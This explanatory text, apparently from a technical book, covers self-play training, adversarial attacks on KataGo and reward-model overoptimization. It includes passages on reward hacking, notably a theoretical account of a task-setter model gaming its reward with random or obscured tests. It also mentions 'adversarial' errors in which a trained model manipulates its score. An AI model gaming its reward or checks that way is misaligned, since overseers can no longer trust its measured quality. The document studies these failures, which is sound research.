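where π is the share of the search that each move received. (The full formula also includes a small penalty on large parameters.) The first term pulls the estimate towards the true result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the proportions that the search found.

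AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, in 2016. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about three games in four. If the scale holds across so wide a gap, the version with search would be favoured by more than 100,000 to one. The network alone still came close to the 3,144 points of the 2015 AlphaGo, which searched before every move and had beaten the European champion.

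AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to generate training games. The new network had to win more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best network so far to replace it. An equally strong network would pass this test about 2 percent of the time.

Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the test and updated a single network continually. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training it separately for three games, with 800 simulations per move. The team used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the self-play games, which explains the short training times.

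| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

### Search as a step from the current network

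The search looks quite different from drawing four answers and keeping the best, but it changes the network's choices in a similar way. Suppose the network gives a move probability p, and the search has visited the move n times out of N and found an average value of Q. The next simulation follows the move with the highest

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n),

where c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has neglected.

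AlphaGo's developers designed this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the resulting shares of the search approximate the solution of a familiar problem. They track the distribution y that maximizes

(average of Q under y) − λ × KL(p, y), with λ = c√N / (A + N),

where A is the number of legal moves. This is a score minus a KL penalty for leaving the latest model, as in the soft choice among many candidates. The divergence here runs in the other direction, averaging ln(p/y) over the network's own moves, so the penalty becomes infinite if y drops any move to which the network gives some probability. With more simulations, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the result depends more on the search and less on the network.

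The solution gives each move a probability of λp/(α − Q), with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that this makes the value plus bonus essentially equal for all moves. The search approaches this solution because each simulation follows the move with the highest total, which lowers that move's bonus and so evens out the totals.

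Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives move A a probability of 90 percent and move B 10 percent. The search finds that B's value is 0.2 higher, which in a game without draws means its chance of winning is ten percentage points higher. With c = 1, a search of 100 simulations raises B's probability to about 59 percent, and one of 800 raises it to about 84 percent. The shorter search moves the distribution 0.73 nats, slightly more than one round of best-of-four does. If the network copied the result of the 100-simulation search exactly and the values stayed the same, two more rounds of 100 simulations would raise B to 85 and then 95 percent.

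The step is mild for a single move, but a game of Go can last more than 200 moves, and the density ratios of the choices multiply over the game. Small improvements to individual moves can therefore produce the large difference in rating between the network alone and the network with search.

### Why compounding helps

If the search in the two-move example were wrong about B, repeated rounds would still make B the usual move, even though it is a bad one. AlphaGo Zero's search depends on v, a learned estimate that has errors just as a reward model does, so the search can favour moves because v overrates the positions they lead to.

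The program then plays the game to its end, and the rules determine who won. Suppose v is 0.4 for a certain kind of position, which means a 70 percent chance of winning, but players who reach such positions win only 40 percent of the time. The search steers games towards these positions, the players lose more often than they win, and training on the results pulls v down towards the true average of −0.2. The more often the search exploits the mistake, the more the training data includes games that correct it. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games and added 25,000 per iteration, so new games replaced all the old ones within 20 iterations.

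Errors compound only if they persist from round to round, as they do in an unchanged reward model. Training a value estimate on actual game results tends to correct its errors. An opponent that learns also helps, because if one side discovers a move that works only against a bad defence, the other side loses games and learns to defend better.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that another advantage of Monte Carlo tree search is that it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs instead select the move with the best evaluation for each player, so a single unusually large error can decide the move.

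AlphaGo Zero's developers let the program's estimate replace the true result in one place. To save computation, the program resigned games that it evaluated as clearly lost. If the evaluation was wrong, a winnable game would count as a loss and confirm the error. The developers therefore disabled resignation in 10 percent of games and adjusted the threshold so that less than 5 percent of resignations would give up a winnable game.

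### A losing strategy that beats KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

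The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

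This *cyclic attack* won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

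The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Its strategy is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

The rules gave the correct result in all these games. The errors were in KataGo's evaluation of certain positions, and millions of correctly scored games had not fixed them, probably because both sides in self-play use the same network. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. The ring survives, so the correct result of the game appears to confirm the mistaken evaluation.

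### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. After several months, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary, using only 32 simulations per move. But when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved versions, it won 47 percent of games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move.

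In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual type of network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

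| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
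| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last adversary in the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates aren't directly comparable because the defenders used different amounts of search, but they show that a new adversary could find a successful attack on every defended program, although some of the attacks failed against deeper search. Defending against a fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program against new ones.

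The vision transformer also lost, so the usual architecture can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining explanation, because a program that only plays copies of itself gains little by exploring cyclic positions. But the defended programs had trained on many of these positions and still misjudged slightly different ones that a human would handle easily.

### Correctness and coverage

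A score is *correct* if it is right for every output it is applied to. *Coverage* is the range of situations that training reaches. The score given by the rules of Go is correct, but a program can learn nothing from it about a kind of position that never arises in its training games.

Repeated rounds affect the two kinds of failure differently. An error in the score does more harm as selection accumulates, which is how learned reward models fail under optimization pressure. A gap in coverage can persist because selection can't correct a weakness that the games don't expose. KataGo could become stronger against ordinary opponents for years while its weakness remained, and no rating from ordinary games would have revealed it.

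Developers therefore need different tests for errors in the score and gaps in coverage. They can find errors by comparing the score with a more trusted judgement of the model's current outputs. To find gaps, they need situations that the training loop doesn't generate, such as games against an opponent trained specifically to win by any legal means.

### Proof checkers and program tests

In mathematics and programming, exact checkers can score results as the rules do in board games. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, but it can't determine whether the formal statement being proved expresses what its author meant. Program tests are weaker because they check only some inputs.

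AUXSPEC, the project that trained models to write formal specifications, gives figures for both limitations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues assembled 3,037 programming problems, each with its requirements written in both a declarative form, which defines a correct output, and an executable form, which a computer can run on test cases. All the specifications had passed tests and been approved by language-model judges. When they tried to prove that the two forms always agree, they found errors in 31 problems, or 1 percent. Most were in the declarative form, which the tests never ran.

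Experts then reviewed 300 of the problems and found errors in 21. In nine cases, both forms contained the same misunderstanding of the original problem, so a proof that they agree could not have exposed it. Tests also missed faults in the programs written to meet the specifications, because small test inputs don't show whether a program will run too slowly or never finish. A language-model judge rejected 19.6 percent of the programs that had passed every test.

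A model can learn a lot even from an imperfect check. The project's nine-billion-parameter model produced an acceptable specification within four attempts for 0.7 percent of the test problems before expert iteration and reinforcement learning with a test-based reward, and for 82.7 percent afterward. However, the evaluation used tests and judges much like those in training, so the figure may count some wrong specifications as successes.

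### A task-setter and a solver

Game programs generate their own training situations by playing against themselves. Developers have tried to reproduce this in programming by having one copy of a model set tasks and another solve them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model insert bugs into real software and then repair them. The model also chose the tests that defined a successful repair. To keep the solver from cheating, the researchers restored the original test files before scoring and deleted the project's history, which could have contained the answer.

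This training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It also worked better than reinforcement learning that used task descriptions and tests supplied by people. A version that trained only on repairing bugs from earlier runs improved less, so continuing to create new tasks seems to have helped.

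Wei and colleagues argue, however, that longer self-play of this kind would not lead to the results seen in Go. In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who loses to a trick has a reason to find an answer to it. The task-setter in this experiment instead earned −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver fixed in all or none of its eight attempts, and 1 − 1.8s for any other bug, where s was the share of attempts that succeeded. The setter therefore does best when the solver succeeds about one time in four or five, whether or not the solver learns anything.

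The setter could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. This keeps the solver's success rate near the setter's ideal, but no repair can improve it. Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't fully prevent this, because a test can calculate an apparently random verdict from the text of the solution. If the tests are fixed, the setter could put the random failure in the program itself and make the code too obscure for the solver to find it.

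The setter can also keep the success rate at its target when every verdict is correct. It can choose one narrow kind of task, such as multiplying long numbers, and keep adding digits as the solver improves. The solver then practises almost nothing else, so the problem is poor coverage rather than the incorrect verdicts that random tests produce.

These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues doubt that a model would find the best ones without understanding its own training setup. They did observe a milder loss of coverage. When they simply asked the setter for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, which taught the solver little. Telling the setter to remove substantial pieces of code and undo past changes gave better results.

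The setter probably had little chance to learn a harmful strategy. Training lasted only 150 steps, and rewarding the setter for the solver's success rate worked barely better than rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping self-play shallow by having setters draw their tasks from large and varied collections of real code and stay close to their original instructions.

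## Why true quality peaks and then falls

When a loop keeps the same reward model, there is no outside result, such as the outcome of a finished game, to correct the reward model's mistakes. The gold reward usually still rises at first, because a reward model fitted to the base model's outputs ranks most of them sensibly. It later falls if the highest scores come from large errors in the reward model rather than from good answers.

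### Noise that only slows progress

Suppose the score is the gold reward plus an error unrelated to quality, and both have normal distributions. The error is a fixed property of each answer, so scoring the answer again gives the same result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proved that if an answer scores c points above average, its gold reward is on average above the mean by

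c × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the gold reward and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real. One round of best-of-four then raises the gold reward by 0.73 standard deviations instead of 1.03, and ten rounds raise it by 3.4 instead of 4.9. The score overstates the improvement more and more, but quality never falls. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

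Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the normal errors to be correlated with quality. Average quality is still a straight-line function of the score, which can slope up or down but can't rise and then fall, so a peak requires some other kind of error. They also found that the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring answers shrinks towards zero even while quality keeps rising, because those answers all have nearly the same score. A weak correlation in a late round therefore doesn't prove that quality has started to fall.

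### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

If one answer is a point better than another, the worse answer needs an error one point larger to reach the same high score. The table shows how many times more likely the better answer is to reach that score.

| Distribution of errors | Worse answer needs an error of 3 | Needs 6 | Needs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 290 | 7 trillion |
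| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

As selection gets stronger, a better answer's advantage grows if errors are normal but disappears if they follow a power law, because an error of 30 is then almost as common as one of 29. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how this affects average quality when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average quality levelled off with exponential errors, but with power-law errors it rose at first and then fell back to 0.5, the average without any selection.

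A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the power-law result. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, strong enough selection on the score gives answers no better than the base model's.

They also proved that when scores have heavy tails, a small KL divergence barely limits how much the average score can rise. Suppose scores follow the power law in the table, so one output in 10^18 scores above a million. A model that produced such outputs once in 100,000 times would have an average score at least ten points higher, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Best-of-four would need about 22 rounds to make these outputs that common.

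Errors of limited size can also produce a peak. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that earns ten undeserved points, and the reward model is otherwise exact. With normally distributed quality, the average gold reward under best-of-four reaches 2.2 standard deviations after three rounds and stays there through the fourth. It drops to 1.0 after the sixth, when nearly every answer contains the phrase. Since nearly all answers now get the same bonus, selection favors quality again, and the average rises to 2.3 after the eighth round. With heavy-tailed errors, there is always a rarer phrase that earns even more, so the average does not recover.

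Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, under best-of-n, the gold reward either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as n grows. Most measured curves look like this. But the theorem places almost no condition on how quality varies with the score, and in the example with the phrase, the gold reward changes direction twice and would still do so if it were capped at five standard deviations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a rise, a fall and a second rise in numerical calculations with log-normal errors.

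### Errors that depend on quality

Heavy tails may not explain what happens with current reward models. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1 percent of the time would be 13 nats from the original model, but its average score would be only about 0.02 points higher.

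If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold reward should keep rising. Experiments show it falling, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality. But the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large errors, so as selection gets stronger, the average quality of the selected answers ends up no higher than that of the best mediocre ones.

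When errors depend on the quality of the answer, a lighter-tailed error distribution can do more harm than a heavier-tailed one, which reverses the usual ranking. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a case in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst answers. Doubling the required score cut the average quality to a quarter with one heavy-tailed error distribution, and to a sixteenth with a lighter-tailed one. Measuring the tail of a reward model's scores is therefore not enough to show that the model is safe to optimize.

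One source of dependence is the training data. Reward models learn from answers that resemble the base model's, and developers usually measure the reward models' accuracy on similar answers. The quantilizer's cost bound applies to the squared error of a score because squared error is never negative. Under that bound, k rounds of best-of-four can multiply the average squared error by up to 4^k, so an average squared error of 0.001 on the base model's outputs could reach 1 after five rounds. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value. They also proved that, in the worst case, every method of choosing among sampled answers has a loss that grows with the reward model's error and with how rare good answers are in the base model.

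Gao and colleagues sort such failures into four categories that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. *Regressional* errors come from independent noise. *Extremal* errors appear only outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training comparisons but stop being better beyond some length. *Causal* errors occur when the reward model relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but selecting for length need not make answers more informative. *Adversarial* errors occur when the model being trained manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues think extremal errors caused most of the decline in their experiments, and that their models were too weak to produce adversarial ones.

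### The first careful measurement

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022 but had not measured it carefully. Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as their simulated gold reward. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the researchers optimized it against each proxy using either best-of-n or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

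In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gains were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two formulas. In the first formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and the results matched the formula's prediction.

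Larger proxies and more comparisons gave a higher gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model writing the answers mattered less than expected. A six-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

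Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers scored by a 12-million-parameter proxy. Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a muddled description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The gold model was evidently flawed too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't measure the gap between its scores and what people want.

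### Why KL can't compare training methods

The gold reward peaked and declined at a much higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how strongly the two methods have optimized a model, because some changes, such as a harmless shift in wording, add KL without affecting any reward. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

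In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning only made training settle closer to the initial model, much as stopping early would have. It did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that model. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

### Later experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and a gold model with seven billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human labellers disagree about that often. They again found overoptimization. They then trained five proxies on the same data from different random starting points, and gave each answer either the lowest of its five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods removed the decline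 in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. Averaging the five scores without a penalty did not remove it when the labels were noisy. Both methods rely on the proxies making different mistakes, so neither would correct an error that all five learned from the same data.

Quality can also peak and then fall without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and similar methods train a language model directly on human comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on writing summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. In runs that allowed large changes, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results, but a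 quadratic in d, like their formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less well established than the rise and fall.

The pattern also appears when the gold reward is exact. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues used a general-purpose reward model to choose among sampled solutions. The share of correct answers rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K and avoids the decline by subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score.

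### How the number of labels limits useful selection

A reward model contains only as much information about quality as its labels supply. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

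Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K nats, then

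gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The proof has two parts. First, even someone who could see the gold reward could raise its average by at most σ√(2K) at a distance of K nats, the same limit that applies to any normally distributed score. Second, M comparisons label at most 2M different answers, and the developers know nothing about the rest, so choosing an unlabelled answer gives an average result. The developers can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM labelled answers that suit the prompt. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, which gives the logarithm in the formula.

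Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. Developers can compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) answers to learn the group's full ranking. For large budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. With such a proxy, a larger KL budget never lowers the expected gold reward, and the gain levels off. This suggests that gold reward declines when a reward model is overconfident and gives high scores to answers about which its data contain little information.

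To test how the gain depends on the number of labels, the researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. They then measured the peak gold reward that best-of-n reached on new prompts with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M and 57.1 percent for a line in M.

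However, a line in ln M explained 99.0 percent, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M) did. The square root had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger proxies. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the benefit of labels grows very slowly, but weaker evidence that it follows √(ln M). The experiment didn't involve human labels or retraining. The theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, so it doesn't cover labels gathered on the model's newest outputs.

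### The laws in rounds

With exact retraining, k rounds of best-of-four are equivalent to one best-of-4^k draw, so Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n can also describe repeated selection and retraining. The table uses illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, that don't come from an experiment.

| Rounds of best-of-four | KL from the base model (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
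| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 10.09 | 3.18 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 12.86 | 3.59 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 19.79 | 4.45 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 26.73 | 5.17 | −0.18 |

The first round brings more than half of the maximum gain. From the third round to the eighth, the gain stays within about 8 percent of its peak, so stopping early loses little of it. If a team stops after three rounds instead of five, it gives up 0.10 of gold reward, but the upper bound on harm from rare disasters falls from 1,024 times the base model's to 64 times.

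The later rows are extrapolations. Best-of-60,000 is equivalent to just under eight rounds, so the experiments never tested the prediction that the model ends up worse than it started.

The best-of-n formula predicts that, whatever the values of α and β, the gain returns to zero at twice the d of the peak, which is four times the KL divergence. For best-of-four with a peak in round 5, that happens in round 19. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Their formula for reinforcement learning reaches zero at 2.7 times the d of the peak, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its gain by about step 2,700.

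Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, doubling the number of comparison labels adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL budget that the labels can support. After the first round, each round of best-of-four adds close to 1.39 nats, so each further round requires four times as many labels. With 300,000 labels and an assumed p of 0.01, the budget is 8.7 nats, or seven rounds. Fourteen rounds would require about five billion labels. These figures are optimistic because they come from the upper bound. With the ranking method that Aouad and colleagues construct, each further round would require 16 times as many labels.

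## Experiments in which the judge gets no new outside labels

The labels used to train a reward model limit how much selection it can support. If developers collect no new ones, every further round relies on the same information. Some developers keep the judge frozen, while others let the model judge itself, so the judge changes from round to round but still gets no new outside labels. Most experiments of either kind cover only three rounds or a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, but some have still produced large failures.

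### Answers that grow longer each round

In 2024 several groups studied iterated preference optimization with a judge that was never retrained. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an open chat model with 7 billion parameters and used a reward model with 34 billion parameters as the judge. The first round used existing pairs of answers. In the second and third rounds, the latest model wrote two answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the better one, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model on the pair.

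They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with GPT-4's own. That judge tends to rate long answers higher, so the benchmark also reports a *length-controlled win rate*, meant to remove the effect of length. After three rounds, the answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and four times as long as the base model's, and many of the extra words were meaningless repetition. The length-controlled win rate was 12 percent, far below the raw rate and below the 17.7 percent the model scored before any training.

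The size of this drop is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper lists different rates for the method, 45.5 percent length-controlled and 57.6 percent raw, with no explanation of the difference. In that comparison, three rounds also did worse than one on two other benchmarks, scoring 18.1 percent against 22.1 percent on Arena-Hard and 6.41 points against 6.50 on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues corrected the problem by adding 0.02 × (length of winner − length of loser), measured in tokens, to the margin that DPO tries to widen. At the start of a round, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer has a margin of 2 instead of 0, which reduces its influence on training. A pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter starts at −2 and has about seven times as much influence (e² = 7.4). With this penalty from the second round on, the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4 to 42.1 and then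 50.5 percent, and answers stayed near 2,000 characters.

GPT-4 was only a partly independent standard, because the reward model had been trained on GPT-4's rankings. Results were less favourable on the GSM8K mathematics problems, where answers can be checked exactly. The length-penalized model solved 73.7 percent of them after the first round and 65.8 percent after the third.

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same growth in length with a different base model and a different frozen judge. They divided a fixed amount of training data among more or fewer rounds. More rounds gave better benchmark scores but much longer answers. They suspect that a model's own answers to a prompt are so similar that the judge can't rank them reliably, and that DPO then overreacts to small differences. GPT-4 Turbo graded the results, but length can be measured without a judge.

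### A learned judge and the judge it imitates

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of repetition from the effect of a flawed judge. They used a reward model with 340 billion parameters as the gold reward to compare answers to 120,000 prompts, then trained a smaller reward model on these comparisons. The table shows how often the trained models beat their starting points, according to the gold reward.

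| Training method | Win rate, 8-billion-parameter model | Win rate, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed comparisons | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Continuous training on gold scores | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Continuous training on the learned reward model's scores | 57.3% | 52.9% |

During training on the learned reward model's score, that score kept rising while the gold reward fell. The figures in the last row are too favorable, because Sun and colleagues used the gold reward on separate prompts to choose which version of each model to keep.

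They also ran three rounds of continuous training on the gold scores. The 70-billion-parameter model improved in every round and by the end beat its starting point on 93.8 percent of a separate set of prompts. Repetition therefore did no visible harm when the same gold reward was used for both training and evaluation. The experiment couldn't reveal flaws in the gold reward, which was itself a learned model.

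The table supports an argument for using a few rounds of *offline* training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of answers, instead of training continuously against a reward model. DPO gave much better results than the learned reward model, though both used the same comparisons. During an offline round, no judge scores the model's new answers, so the model is not rewarded for finding the judge's mistakes. Sun and colleagues say only that offline methods can be competitive when developers have human comparisons but no strong judge.

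Offline training can fail when the data include too few comparisons of a poor answer. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) constructed cases with three possible answers, in which the data cover the best answer well but include a poor answer in just one comparison. If the poor answer is one point worse, it still wins that comparison 27 percent of the time under the usual formula for human choices. They proved that in such cases DPO and several similar methods have at least a 10 percent chance of favouring the poor answer so strongly that the model loses more than 0.15 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues' experiment also shows that three mostly offline rounds are enough to cause a serious failure when the judge labels new answers between rounds.

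### Models that reward their own answers

A frozen judge can limit further progress once the model has outgrown it. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues proposed *self-rewarding* models in 2024. The current model writes several answers, grades them itself and trains on the resulting preferences, so its judging can improve along with its writing. But there are no outside labels to correct a preference that affects both its writing and its judging. Shen and colleagues cite this work as one of the studies in which answers grew longer over the rounds. In their own tests, a language model grading answers was a less accurate judge than a small dedicated reward model.

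For problems with short final answers, the model can vote instead. In *test-time reinforcement learning* (Zuo et al., 2025), the model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This can work surprisingly well at first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a case in which only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong answer twice and eight other wrong answers once each. The vote wrongly rewards the two matching answers but correctly gives the other eight nothing, so eight of the ten rewards are correct.

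This protection disappears as the model becomes more consistent. If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, all ten rewards are wrong. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent while the training reward rose. Both measurements used known answers that were not used in training.

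Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, explain the mechanism with a simplified reward equal to the probability that another sample gives the same answer. Under one standard form of training, the log-odds between answers i and j then change at the rate

p_i − p_j,

so whichever answer leads pulls further ahead, and it does so faster as its lead grows. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the right one 0.35 and another wrong one 0.25. The average reward is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. The right answer's reward is slightly above this average, so its probability rises at first, at the expense of the third answer. As the leader grows, the average overtakes it, and the right answer then declines towards zero. Accuracy therefore peaks and falls, even though the reward never changes its definition.

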